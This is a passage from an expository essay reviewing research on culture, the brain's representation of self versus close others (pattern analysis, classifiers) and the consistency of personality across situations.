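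Gilliam and Gutchess then added 29 students from a second study and again found a link between preference for America and the self advantage, though it was barely significant (β = 0.26, p = 0.046). The original 35 make up more than half of this combined sample, so it is not an independent replication. For the estimate to fall from 0.41 to 0.26, the link must have been much weaker among the added students. A simple weighted average suggests about 0.1 for them, although the combined analysis also adjusted for other variables and their sessions were only about seven and a half months apart.

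Some of the change may also have come from students thinking of a different person the second time. Most chose their mother, a best friend or a romantic partner. Among the 26 who remembered their earlier choice, only half had picked the same person both times. A student who switched from her mother to a new boyfriend might well remember fewer close-other words without any change in how she thinks about herself. Gilliam and Gutchess found no memory difference between those who had switched and those who hadn't, but with 13 people in each group, they could have detected only a very large difference.

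### A larger memory advantage and a smaller neural one

In May 2026 the same laboratory published *Influence of acculturation on the ERP correlates of self- and other-referencing*, a study of acculturation, memory and brain activity. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and main analyses before seeing the results. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG tracks changes over thousandths of a second, much faster than fMRI, but it shows only roughly where in the brain a signal comes from.

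The students judged words about themselves, a close other and a farm animal while wearing a cap with 32 electrodes. The researchers averaged each student's voltage over all the words of one kind, which leaves the part of the signal that reliably follows a word. They focused on three components. The P300 is a positive voltage between about 250 and 500 milliseconds after the word appears, and they took it as a sign of attention. The late frontal positivity (strongest towards the front of the head) and the late positive potential (strongest further back) come between about 500 and 1,000 milliseconds and are supposed to reflect deeper thought about the word's meaning.

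The researchers measured acculturation as a composite of seven scores, including preference for America over China, self-construal, attitudes to tradition and conformity, and how easily the students were adapting. They predicted that more acculturated students would remember more self words relative to close-other words and show a larger difference between the two in all three components.

| Self compared with close other | Expected link with acculturation | Observed β |
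|---|---|---|
| Memory (60 students) | Positive | 0.31 |
| Late frontal positivity (53 students) | Positive | −0.3 |
| Late positive potential (53 students) | Positive | −0.3 |
| P300 (53 students) | Positive | −0.11, not significant |

As predicted, students remembered self words better than close-other words, and the more acculturated students had a larger advantage. This compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's memory changed. In an earlier comparison of this kind, using the 92 students from the first round, *Influence of acculturation and cultural values on the self-reference effect* (2024) found that neither orientation towards America nor self-construal predicted the self advantage. The researchers think their new composite may be more sensitive. But it also includes how comfortable and happy the students felt in the United States, so its link to the self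 advantage may have as much to do with settling in as with American values.

More acculturated students had a smaller neural difference between self and close other in both late components, the opposite of the preregistered prediction, although the difference was still positive on average. The two components cover the same half-second and share an electrode, and the researchers say they are hard to tell apart, so these are hardly separate findings. Both p-values were 0.03, which is weak support given six preregistered neural tests. The data were also noisy for some people, because the researchers accepted anyone with at least five usable trials of each kind. The prediction clearly failed, but the opposite relationship needs to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it.

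The researchers suggest that students who have absorbed American habits find it easier to think about themselves, so doing it takes less neural effort. That would explain how memory could improve while the neural difference shrank, but reaction times did not support this explanation.

If the reversal is real, it also complicates the interpretation of the scanning studies. Ng and colleagues' result is interesting mainly because a larger neural gap between self and mother seems to indicate a sharper distinction between them. Here, students with a smaller neural gap had the sharper distinction in memory. EEG and fMRI measure different things, so their results need not agree, but it is risky to infer how sharply someone distinguishes two people from the size of a neural difference alone.

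### Temporary switching and lasting change

The priming effect that Chiao and colleagues found is less closely connected than they suggest to how the brain allows people to adapt to a new culture. Priming works on bicultural people because they already know both outlooks, and it changes which one comes to mind. Someone who has just moved to Boston hasn't yet learned much of the second outlook. There is also no evidence that the priming effect lasts. The scanner task in Chicago took about ten minutes, and nobody tested the students again the next day.

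Lasting change and priming are also hard to separate in practice. A Chinese student at an American university is surrounded by the sort of cues that experimenters use as primes, so a change between two test sessions might be a lasting change in outlook or only a temporary effect of the surroundings. Gilliam and Gutchess gave all their tests in Mandarin to avoid priming American values through the language. They also compared students who took the test in China with those who took it in the United States and found no difference, but this check is weak because only about seven students were in China at the second session.

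Priming the same immigrants repeatedly over several years could show whether migration changes their cultural outlooks or only which outlook usually comes to mind. If it changed only which one comes to mind, their responses after Chinese or American primes would stay as they were on arrival, and only their responses after neutral images would change. If the outlooks themselves were changing, responses after Chinese or American primes should change too.

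Time alone does not seem to produce lasting change. In the Brandeis research, months spent in the United States did not correlate with the other measures of acculturation or predict changes in memory. Age on arrival may matter more. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2011 that younger immigrants acculturate faster, but the same group later found no sensitive period after which acculturation becomes harder.

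The self-construal scores of the 35 students who returned were also quite stable. Their relative independence at the first session correlated at 0.82 with their relative independence roughly 16 months later, which is about as high as can be expected from a questionnaire this noisy. Students who saw themselves as more independent than their classmates at the start mostly still did later, though a correlation would miss a shift that everyone shared.

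## Whether shared activation means shared representation

Thinking about two different people can produce the same average activity in the mPFC but different patterns across its voxels. So even if Zhu and colleagues (2007) had scanned hundreds of Chinese students instead of 13, and had found exactly the same average activity for self and mother, they couldn't have concluded that the students represented the two people in the same way.

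Other researchers have since found, in Chinese, Japanese and American samples, that patterns of activity in the mPFC distinguish the self from other people, although the patterns have a lot in common. So equal activation is poor evidence that someone's brain fails to separate self from mother. But as of late 2026, no one seems to have used pattern analysis to compare cultures.

### How researchers compare patterns

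Here is an invented region of four voxels and its responses to three people:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mother | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Celebrity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The region responds equally to self and mother on average, but voxels 2 and 3 respond quite differently. To measure how similar two patterns are, researchers usually calculate the Pearson correlation across voxels:

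r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here *x* and *y* are one voxel's responses to the two people, x̄ and ȳ are the regional averages, and Σ means adding up over all the voxels. For self and mother, every response is 1.5 above or below the average, and the four products on the top line are 2.25, −2.25, −2.25 and 2.25. They add up to zero, so *r* is zero. Pattern dissimilarity is then

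dissimilarity = 1 − r

which is 0 when two patterns have the same shape, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposites. For self and mother it is 1.

The region responds less to the celebrity than to the mother, but the two patterns rise and fall together, so their dissimilarity is 0. The formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, so the overall strength of the response doesn't affect the result. A region can also respond equally strongly to two people while its patterns for them are unrelated.

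Real correlations need a baseline too, because all the patterns partly reflect the shared task of reading a word and choosing an answer. A self–mother correlation of 0.7 would be interesting if the self–celebrity correlation were 0.4, but not if that were also 0.7.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes such comparisons systematic. Researchers calculate the dissimilarity of every pair of conditions and check how well the results match what a theory predicts:

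| Pair | Invented region | Prediction if the self is unique | Prediction if the mother is part of the self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self and mother | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Self and celebrity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mother and celebrity | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Another method is pattern classification. Researchers train a program on patterns labelled "self" or "other", and it assigns each voxel a weight so that the weighted sum tends to be high for one label and low for the other. The weights define a direction in the space of voxel responses, comparable to the persona directions that researchers look for in a language model's internal activations. The researchers then test the program on new patterns. If the two labels are equally common, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A classifier can succeed even when two patterns are highly correlated, provided they differ consistently.

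### Chinese students' patterns for themselves and their mothers

In *Neural representations of the multidimensional self in the cortical midline structures*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2018) applied RSA to the comparison most relevant here, between self and mother. They scanned 71 students in Beijing and analysed data from 69, a sample about five times the size of the Chinese group in 2007. Han was an author of both studies. The students judged whether words described themselves, their mother or a celebrity. The words were personality traits, physical attributes ("big eyes") or social roles ("student"), giving nine conditions of 40 judgements each.

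Feng and colleagues drew a sphere with a 15-millimetre radius around every voxel in the brain, which holds about 240 voxels at their resolution, and correlated the patterns for self, mother and celebrity inside it. In the mPFC and posterior cingulate, the patterns for mother and celebrity resembled each other more than either resembled the pattern for self. The researchers detected no difference between self–mother and self–celebrity similarity, even at a relaxed threshold. With 69 people, a test at that threshold would detect a difference of half a standard deviation at a given voxel about nine times in ten.

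These results fit the prediction that the self is unique and do not support the prediction that the mother is part of the self. The average activation also fits, since the mPFC responded more strongly to the self than to the mother, and more strongly to the mother than to the celebrity. The 2007 study found no self–mother difference in its Chinese group, probably because 13 students were too few.

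When Feng and colleagues analysed the three kinds of word separately, the mother and celebrity patterns resembled each other more than the self and celebrity patterns did, but only for personality traits. They suggest this is because anyone can observe a person's appearance and social roles, whereas people know their own minds directly and have to infer other people's. That may be right, but each analysis used only a third of the data, so not finding an effect for appearance and roles is weak evidence that there is none.

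In the posterior cingulate, the students' patterns for their own traits, appearance and roles also differed from one another more than the corresponding patterns for their mother or the celebrity did. In the mPFC, they differed more than those for the celebrity. *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others* (2019) describes a similar effect for mental states, comparing the self with a friend or family member and with a more distant person. People presumably make finer distinctions about themselves because they know more.

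Noisier self patterns could also explain both of Feng and colleagues' results. Noise lowers correlations between patterns just as it lowers correlations between questionnaire scores and brain responses. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities.

Suppose that the true correlation is 0.8 for all three pairs of people, so the self is not special. If the mother and celebrity patterns each have a reliability of 0.6, their observed correlation will be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the self pattern has a reliability of only 0.4, its observed correlation with each of the others will be 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39. The self will then look equally far from mother and celebrity, as in the Beijing data. Noise would also make a student's patterns for her own traits, appearance and roles look more different from one another.

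This worry is realistic. In *The Self-Concept Is Represented in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues (2023) found that Japanese students' mPFC patterns were less consistent between scanning runs when they judged themselves than when they judged a friend (p = 0.014). In Beijing, however, the self produced the strongest mPFC response, and stronger responses usually give more reliable patterns. Feng and colleagues' analysis can't settle the matter because they compared uncorrected correlations.

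### Telling self from other with a classifier

Classification is a useful check because noise can lower a correlation but can't help a classifier label new data correctly. *Overlapping Functional Representations of Self- and Other-Related Thought are Separable* (Parelman, Doré and colleagues, 2021) combined three American experiments in which a total of 142 participants judged whether trait words described themselves or someone else. The researchers trained a classifier on data from about 80 per cent of the participants and tested it on 384 short blocks of judgements from the other 32.

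The classifier labelled 58.9 per cent of the blocks correctly using data from the mPFC alone (95 per cent interval 54 to 64) and 67.7 per cent using data from the whole brain (62 to 73). These intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 384 blocks were independent, but each person contributed 12 blocks, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

An accuracy of 59 per cent shows that the mPFC pattern carries some information about whom a person is judging, but not much that generalises across people. A classifier trained on one group and tested on another can use only differences that occur in roughly the same place in everybody's brain. In the *Supplementary Materials*, the most reliable voxel weights had the same sign as an ordinary self-minus-other contrast in 98 per cent of cases. The classifier therefore relied mostly on the fact that some parts of the mPFC respond more to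 the self and some respond more to other people. This difference still counts against a complete overlap, but it is fairly coarse, and a good contrast map would have shown it.

The weights for the self peaked in the middle of the mPFC, with peaks for other people both above and below. The correlation between a voxel's height in the region and its weight was only 0.09, which doesn't fit the simple arrangement some earlier research had suggested, with the self at the bottom and others at the top.

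In two of the three experiments, the other person was Barack Obama, then president, so the classifier may have separated someone the participants knew intimately from someone they had only seen on television. In the third, 43 participants judged a friend, and a classifier trained on that experiment alone produced a less clear map. Parelman and colleagues attribute this to a smaller sample and a different task. But one of the Obama experiments had only 39 participants, and its map matched the overall result well. A friend may be harder to distinguish from the self than a president is.

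Larger datasets have since given better accuracy. *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* (2026) used data from 390 people. In data they had not been trained on, its classifiers identified judgements about the self with 82 per cent accuracy and judgements about another person with 77 per cent. Christian and Nastase (2026), in *Hierarchical systems in the default mode network*, had people infer their own or another person's mental states. Patterns in the ventral mPFC reflected these inferences only when they concerned the self, while patterns in the dorsal mPFC reflected both kinds. As in Moran and colleagues' experiment, the overlap was confined to part of the mPFC.

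*Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 35 Japanese students. The students judged whether traits described themselves and whether traits described a close friend, who is a better test than a president. In a control task, they judged whether the traits were positive or negative. The researchers detected no difference in average mPFC activity between self and friend. By the logic of the 2007 comparison, that would have been evidence that Japanese people include their friends in the self.

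The patterns of activation, however, differed between self and friend in the mPFC and the posterior cingulate. The researchers trained a classifier for each student to distinguish the two, using four scanning runs, and tested it on the fifth. They did this within small spheres across the brain, after subtracting each sphere's average so that the classifier couldn't rely on overall activation. In an mPFC region that they defined from other people's studies, accuracy was 63 per cent. The students had answered more slowly about themselves (1.21 seconds against 1.14), but a classifier trained to distinguish slow blocks from fast ones was only 52 per cent accurate, so speed probably doesn't explain the result.

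### What self and other patterns have in common

In the same 35 students, RSA showed that the patterns for self and friend were also more alike than expected by chance. People who judge anyone's character have to recall events and consult their feelings, so Levorsen and colleagues added two tasks to find out whether these processes explained the similarity. In the introspection task, students reported how a picture made them feel. In the autobiographical memory task, they silently filled in missing words in descriptions of their own past. Each task had a separate control task.

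The researchers then predicted each voxel's response to self-judgement from its responses to the friend, introspection and memory tasks. Because noise makes perfect prediction impossible, they estimated the maximum explainable variance by adding the self pattern from a different run as a predictor. The three tasks together explained 79 per cent of this explainable variance. Each task explained some variance that the other two did not, so introspection and memory account for only part of what self and friend share. The remaining 21 per cent may be specific to thinking about oneself.

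The 79 per cent is probably too high, because Levorsen and colleagues subtracted the same control pattern from both the self and the friend patterns. If the self, friend and control patterns were unrelated and equally variable, the two differences would still correlate at 0.5 because both contain the control pattern. The researchers allowed for this when they tested for statistical significance, but the percentage still includes the correlation created by the shared control. They also had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

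They also conclude that at least eight mental processes take place during self-judgement, seven shared with the other tasks and one specific to the self. But three predictors always divide the explained variance into seven parts (three unique, three shared by a pair and one shared by all), and four would have divided it into 15. All seven parts were significant, which shows that the tasks overlap in complicated ways but not how many processes are involved.

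Researchers can also use classifiers to test directly whether people use a common code for themselves and others. They train a classifier to read some content, such as approval or disapproval, from judgements about the self, then test it on judgements about someone else. In *Default egocentrism* (2023), classifiers trained on people's own social and political attitudes could also read the positions they attributed to others, and vice versa. Parelman and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment by Oosterwijk and colleagues with a similar result for emotions, actions and bodily feelings.

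An activation pattern can contain both what someone is thinking and whom it is about. "I am honest" and "my mother is honest" may share the part for honesty and differ in the part for the person. Sharing the first part doesn't mean that anyone confuses themselves with their mother. On this view, we should expect some shared activation in every culture, because it would be wasteful to have a separate concept of honesty for each person one knows.

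Similar patterns can even occur in different people's brains. Robert Chavez and Dylan Wagner scanned groups of friends who judged themselves and one another. They found that the pattern in a person's brain during self-judgment resembled the patterns in their friends' brains when the friends thought about that person. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Models of Our Selves Reflected in Our Friends* (2019), Chavez compares a friend's representation to an architect's scale model, which is smaller and less detailed than the building. The friends had similar information about the person without being part of that person. Similar information is also the more modest explanation when one brain produces similar patterns for self and mother.

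### How important an attribute is

Most studies compare the self with another person as a whole. Levorsen and colleagues (2023) instead studied what distinguishes one self-description from another. In two experiments, students (28 in one, 35 in the other) first listed at least 30 things about themselves. They later rated 80 items for how well each described them and how important it was to their identity. The two ratings can differ, since someone may be right-handed without caring about it. The researchers chose 40 items for each student so that the various ratings were not too closely correlated, then scanned the students while they answered "Describes you?" for each item.

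The 40 items form 780 pairs. The researchers tested whether two items close in importance also evoked similar patterns, holding constant how well the items described the student, how positive and familiar they were, how strongly they evoked memories, and several other features. In both experiments, patterns in the mPFC varied with importance. The researchers found no such relationship for how well an item described the student. Average activation in the mPFC did not rise or fall detectably with either rating, so comparing only averages would have missed the effect.

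In the second experiment, the students also judged a friend. Their mPFC patterns did not detectably reflect how important an item was to the friend's identity, or to their own identity while they were thinking about the friend. Levorsen and colleagues conclude that the mPFC represents the self-concept in terms of how important things are to a person's identity.

This supports a version of Moran and colleagues' idea that the mPFC responds to whatever matters to someone's self-concept. But the areas that reflected importance in the two experiments, which covered 306 and 280 voxels, had only 25 voxels in common. The effect of importance was significant and the effect of description was not, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. Neither experiment had participants judge their mothers. If a Chinese student's mother is part of her self-concept, the student's mPFC patterns while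 she judges her mother should vary with how much each of her mother's traits matters to the student's own identity. No one appears to have tested this, although it would test the interdependence theory more directly than any comparison of average activity.

The students' descriptions of themselves were also quite steady. In the first experiment, each student's ratings from before, during and after the scan, made over about a week, correlated at 0.74 on average. But the researchers excluded people whose answers were very inconsistent, so the full group may have been less steady. They excluded seven people in the second experiment, where they also counted inconsistency about the friend.

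### Closeness and the self pattern

If people include close others in the self, thinking about someone closer should evoke a pattern of brain activity more like the one evoked by thinking about oneself. *Self-other representation in the social brain reflects social connection* (Courtney and Meyer, 2020) reports a study in which 43 participants in the United States judged 16 people: themselves, five close others, five acquaintances and five celebrities. They also rated how close they felt to each person, from 1 to 100.

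The mPFC patterns fell into three clusters: the self alone, everyone the participant knew personally, and the celebrities. Courtney and Meyer chose this three-way division because it seemed to fit the data, so its fit to the same data does not independently confirm it. The clusters were also loose, with an average separation score of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. But *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition* (2022) reports a similar structure in people who thought about targets ranging from their present self to the Queen. The main division in that study was between self and other, and social distance was secondary.

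In Courtney and Meyer's data, average mPFC activation rose clearly with closeness (p < 0.001), but the similarity of activation patterns to the self pattern rose much less. Pattern similarity did not increase steadily from celebrities through acquaintances to close others (p = 0.15), and its relationship with closeness ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). Only the comparison of close others with everybody else was significant (p = 0.007). The researchers also could not separate the effects of closeness, familiarity and perceived similarity, because ratings of the three were so highly correlated (above 0.71). The patterns for friends may be more like the self pattern because people know their friends well or think their friends have similar traits to their own.

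Lonelier participants had less similar patterns for self and others in the mPFC, but more similar ones in the posterior cingulate. If pattern similarity measured how far people include others in themselves, lonelier people would include others both less and more. It makes more sense to treat similarity in each region as a separate fact about how people process social information.

Together with Feng and colleagues' results, these findings run against the cultural prediction. The Americans' patterns for close others were slightly more self-like than their patterns for other people, while the Chinese students' patterns for their mothers were not detectably more self-like than their patterns for a celebrity. This doesn't show that Americans are more interdependent, because results from separate laboratories can't replace a direct comparison.

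### What a comparison of cultures would need

A cross-cultural study would have to compare self–mother similarity between groups, after allowing for noise. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.8 in both Beijing and Copenhagen, but patterns have a reliability of 0.6 on one scanner and 0.3 on the other. The observed correlations will be 0.48 and 0.24, and it will look as though one culture merges self and mother twice as much. Researchers can correct for this by splitting each person's data into halves and calculating

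corrected similarity = r(self, mother) / √[r(self, self′) × r(mother, mother′)]

where self′ and mother′ are patterns from the other half of the data. In this example, the correction brings both groups back to 0.8. It works badly when patterns are very unreliable, because it then divides by a number close to zero, so each person would need a lot of trials.

The researchers would have to calculate similarity within each person before averaging, because fine patterns don't line up from one brain to another. They would also need to compare other pairs, because the interdependence theory predicts a group difference specific to close others. If Chinese participants showed higher similarity between self and public figure as well as between self and mother, the difference would concern how they judge people in general.

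They should also test whether a classifier trained to tell important from unimportant facts about the self can do the same for facts about the mother. If it worked better in the Chinese group, that would be the best evidence so far that culture affects how similarly people represent their mothers and themselves.

### What voxels can't show

Even such a study would measure patterns over voxels, not individual neurons. If some neurons respond only to the self and others only to the mother, but the two kinds are evenly mixed in every voxel, the two conditions will produce the same pattern even though they activate different neurons. A study's failure to separate two conditions is therefore weak evidence that the brain represents them identically.

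A classifier may be able to tell thoughts about oneself from thoughts about others even if people use the same kind of representation for everyone. It may pick up on the different words on the screen, or on people's stronger feelings about themselves. The brain also may not use the difference the classifier found. Researchers can control for particular alternative explanations, as Levorsen and colleagues did for speed, but not for all of them at once.

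Brain damage can show what a region is needed for. Levorsen and colleagues describe a 74-year-old patient, J.S., with extensive damage to the medial prefrontal area. He rated his own traits on two occasions, and his answers were less consistent than those of healthy people. They also agreed less well with ratings of him by a nurse who had known him for five years. When J.S. rated the nurse, his answers were consistent and matched the nurse's self-ratings. He had apparently lost some of his knowledge of himself while keeping his knowledge of someone else, which would be hard to explain if both depended on the same representation. One patient can't settle the question, and J.S. rated a nurse rather than his mother. His inconsistent answers also concern his self-concept, and don't show whether his behavior had become less consistent.

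## Whether a context-dependent self-concept makes character less definite

Anyone who infers an unsettled character from a shifting self-concept has to explain how one leads to the other. In steps, the inference is:

1. People's representations of themselves vary with culture and context.
2. A subject has a definite character only if it has a representation of itself that doesn't depend on context.
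3. So human character is less definite than people usually suppose.

The evidence supports a modest version of premise 1. Premise 2 is probably false for most traits, though it may hold for a few, such as integrity. The conclusion is still partly true, because people behave less consistently than most of us expect. But psychologists have had evidence of that since studies of children in the 1920s, and that evidence doesn't depend on any finding about culture or the brain.

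### What "context-dependent" can mean

Most of the imaging studies compare groups. Even if Danish and Chinese people differ on average in how they think about themselves, each person may have a self-concept that never changes. Similarly, people in Copenhagen and Beijing speak different languages, but there is still a fact about which language a given person speaks.

A self-concept can also change within one person, as when a student thinks of herself as shy with professors and loud with friends. The priming experiments looked for changes of this kind, with mixed results. But if the student gives the same two descriptions of herself next month, together they are a good account of how she sees herself.

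Or there may be no fact about what the person is like. Her answers would then drift even when the situation stayed the same, her behaviour would show no more pattern than her answers, and watching her for longer wouldn't reveal one. Only this would make her character indefinite. Differences between groups and changes between situations aren't evidence for it. If someone is reliably quieter with her parents than with her friends, that is a stable fact about her.

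The argument seems persuasive when we confuse these meanings. Premise 1 sounds right because groups differ and people change between situations, and it's easy to conclude from it that there is no fact about what anyone is like.

### Which traits, and whose

A character can be definite in which traits the subject has and in where the subject ends and other people begin. The research on self and mother bears mainly on the boundary between people. A woman whose self-concept includes her mother might still be consistently honest, while a man who sees himself as entirely separate from his family might be honest only some of the time.

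Even the evidence that interdependent people have a less definite boundary between self and others is weaker than it looks. In Chinese students, patterns of mPFC activity differ between thinking about themselves and thinking about their mothers, and Markus and Kitayama deny that interdependent people merge with others. If a daughter feels ashamed whenever someone insults her mother, her shame depends on her mother's standing, but the disposition is her own, and an observer could predict it with confidence.

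A harder case is a family that makes all its important decisions together. If a son has never chosen a job or a home alone, there may be no settled answer to what he would choose by himself. That would be a gap in his individual character, and it could be more common where families make more decisions jointly. But the gap would come from how the family lives, and a scan showing equal activation for self and mother wouldn't reveal it.

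### A measure of consistency

Definiteness is the degree to which there is one stable answer to the question of what character a subject has. To measure it for a trait such as talkativeness, researchers can record many people several times in each of several settings, and divide each record into four parts:

talkativeness = setting average + person + person-by-situation + residual

The setting average is how much people in general talk there. Everybody is quieter in a library, so this part doesn't describe anyone in particular. The person part is how much more or less someone talks than average across all the settings. The person-by-situation part is how much more or less they consistently talk in one setting than their general level would suggest. The residual is whatever doesn't repeat, including passing moods and measurement errors.

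Leaving out the setting average, and writing V for the variance of each part, the usual measure is

consistency = V(person) / [V(person) + V(person-by-situation) + V(residual)]

This is also the correlation to expect between people's talkativeness on one occasion in one setting and on one occasion in another. A companion measure counts everything stable about the person, whether or not it is the same everywhere:

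repeatability = [V(person) + V(person-by-situation)] / [V(person) + V(person-by-situation) + V(residual)]

It is the correlation to expect between two occasions in the same setting. Here are three invented populations:

| | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between persons | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Person-by-situation variance | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Residual variance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
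| Consistency | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Repeatability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

People in B are half as consistent as people in A, but anyone who knows both the person and the setting can predict their behaviour as well as in A. People in C are just as consistent as people in B but much less predictable. If a context-dependent self-concept turns A into B, character becomes more complicated but no less definite. The argument that it makes character less definite works only if it turns A into C.

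A weakness of both ratios is that they depend on how much people differ from one another. In a village where everyone is always honest, the variance between persons is close to zero, so the ratios are low even though nobody's honesty is in doubt. Strong social norms could lower them in the same way, so a comparison between countries should also report the size of the residual. The formulas also assume that the separate people have already been identified, so they can measure only how settled a person's traits are.

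### Stable profiles in a summer camp

Whether real people are more like B or C depends on whether their variation between situations repeats. The best-known test is in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995), which addresses the old puzzle of why people seem to have broad traits when their behaviour in one situation only weakly predicts their behaviour in another.

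Mischel and Shoda describe a study in which observers watched children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child reacted when another child teased or provoked them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers compared each child's reactions with the average for each situation. This gave every child an if–then profile, such as "if an adult warns him, he is much more verbally aggressive than other children; if a child approaches him, he is less verbally aggressive than they are".

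Three invented students show how someone can be inconsistent across situations and still have a stable profile. Their scores measure how talkative each was in two different weeks, and the average student scores 5 in every setting.

| | With friends | With parents | With professors | Average | Correlation between weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, then 7 | 2, then 3 | 5, then 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
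| Ben | 2, then 3 | 8, then 7 | 5, then 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Cara | 8, then 3 | 2, then 5 | 5, then 7 | 5 | −0.5 |

All three have the same average, so a researcher who looked only at averages would find no difference between them. But Ana and Ben have clear and opposite characters, while we can say little about Cara except that she varies.

The children at the camp fell in between. When the researchers split each child's record into two samples and correlated the profiles, the average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. If the variation had been random, the correlations would have been about zero. Child 9 had a correlation of 0.89 and was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression after a warning from an adult. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child made a friendly approach.

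Aggression and compliance also had stable profiles across the three unpleasant situations alone, so the pattern wasn't just some children reacting badly to unpleasant events. But the profile for whining was no longer reliable there (0.08), and even a correlation of 0.47 leaves much of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation is surely measurement noise and some may be real indefiniteness, but the camp study can't separate the two.

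Allowing conditions in a description of character creates a problem, because a long enough list of them can fit any behaviour after the fact. Being rude on one particular date, for example, isn't a trait. To count towards character, the conditions should be few and general, and they should predict new behaviour. Mischel and Shoda's conditions mostly meet these criteria. Being teased can happen in the dining hall or during woodwork, and the profiles partly carried over from one sample of events to another. AI personas raise the same issue, since a prompt is also a condition.

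### How self-descriptions change between settings

*Who am I?* (Kanagawa, Cross and Markus, 2001) compared how 128 Japanese and 133 American women, all students, described themselves in one of four settings: alone in a booth, with another student, with a faculty member, or in a group. The setting affected the Japanese women's descriptions more than the American women's.

This supports premise 1 for groups, but each woman described herself in only one setting. The results don't show whether any one woman's answers would change with the setting, or whether she would give the same answers in the same setting a month later. They therefore can't distinguish a stable if–then self-concept from an unstable one. A student may also choose her words more carefully in front of a professor without thinking of herself any differently.

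In 2007, English and Chen distinguished between the two possibilities by comparing Asian Americans, mostly of East Asian descent, with European Americans. The Asian Americans' ratings of their own traits varied more from one relationship to another, mainly when one of the relationships was with their family. Within each relationship, though, their ratings were about as stable over time as the European Americans'. The Asian Americans' self-concepts were therefore closer to those of invented population B than to those of C.

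English and Chen later found that European Americans who saw themselves differently in different relationships tended to feel less authentic and have worse relationships, while Asian Americans showed no such tendency. But in both groups, people whose self-ratings shifted over time within the same relationship tended to have both problems. People in both groups apparently have more trouble with an unstable view of themselves than with one that depends on the relationship.

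Church, Alvarez and colleagues tested the same distinction more widely in *Self-concept consistency and short-term stability in eight cultures* (2012). They asked 1,384 students to rate how well 30 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "careless", described them in general and with close friends, parents, professors, younger relatives and strangers. In every country but Venezuela, most of the students repeated the ratings about a month later.

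| | Different roles, same session | Same role, a month apart | If–then profile, a month apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Australia | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Philippines | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Malaysia | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| China | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Chinese students described themselves as consistently across roles as Americans did. This is a problem for the argument because most of the brain research behind it used Chinese participants. Church and colleagues mention an earlier study by Boucher in which Chinese participants were modestly less consistent than Americans. *The dialectical self*, a review chapter, concludes that East Asians in general have more variable and contextual views of themselves, but in the eight-country data only the Japanese clearly differed from the others.

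The first two columns are correlations across the 30 adjectives within each person, not the consistency ratio defined above. Nearly everyone presumably rates themselves as more kind than wasteful in every role, which raises the correlations in every country. The if–then profiles avoid this because the researchers subtracted the country's average for each role. On that measure, the Japanese students were as stable as the Americans.

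Some of the Japanese difference may be ordinary unreliability in the ratings. The Japanese students' ratings for the same role, made a month apart, correlated at only 0.64. For different roles, rated in a single session, the correlation was 0.21 lower. The Australians' correlation fell by 0.19, from 0.82 for the same role to 0.63 for different roles. The difference in timing makes this comparison rough, but it suggests that role may have mattered about as much in Australia as in Japan.

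The change in a student's rating when they answered again for the same role is a better measure of definiteness. On a five-point scale, the average change was 0.47 in Australia, 0.54 in China, 0.55 in the United States, 0.63 in Japan, 0.64 in Mexico and the Philippines, and 0.66 in Malaysia. Some groups' views of themselves therefore seem a little less settled than others', which is the sort of evidence the argument needs. But the differences are small, about a tenth of a point between Japan and the United States, and they don't follow an East-West divide.

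Church and colleagues also tested possible explanations for the Japanese students' greater variation between roles. Self-construal didn't explain it. Dialecticism, a style of thinking that accepts contradictions and expects things to change, was a better candidate. When they held it constant, the standardised difference between Japan and the United States fell from 0.30 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. Part of the dialecticism questionnaire measures whether people adapt their behaviour to circumstances, which is close to measuring variation between roles. But the parts about contradiction and changes of mind also explained some of the differences between Japan and other countries.

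Accepting contradictions is different from including one's mother in one's self-concept. Someone who thinks dialectically may be more willing to say she is both shy and outgoing, as most people are.

### What people do from day to day

All these results concern what people say about themselves. Locke and colleagues (2017) list several of psychologists' names for this kind of consistency, including "identity consistency" and "self-continuity", each measured by how far people report the same traits in different contexts. Records of what people do and feel matter more for character.

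In 2001 William Fleeson published three studies in which Americans reported several times a day, for two to three weeks, how they were acting at that moment. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait. For example, someone who was generally quiet was sometimes very talkative. But each person's average over one half of their reports predicted their average over the other half almost perfectly.

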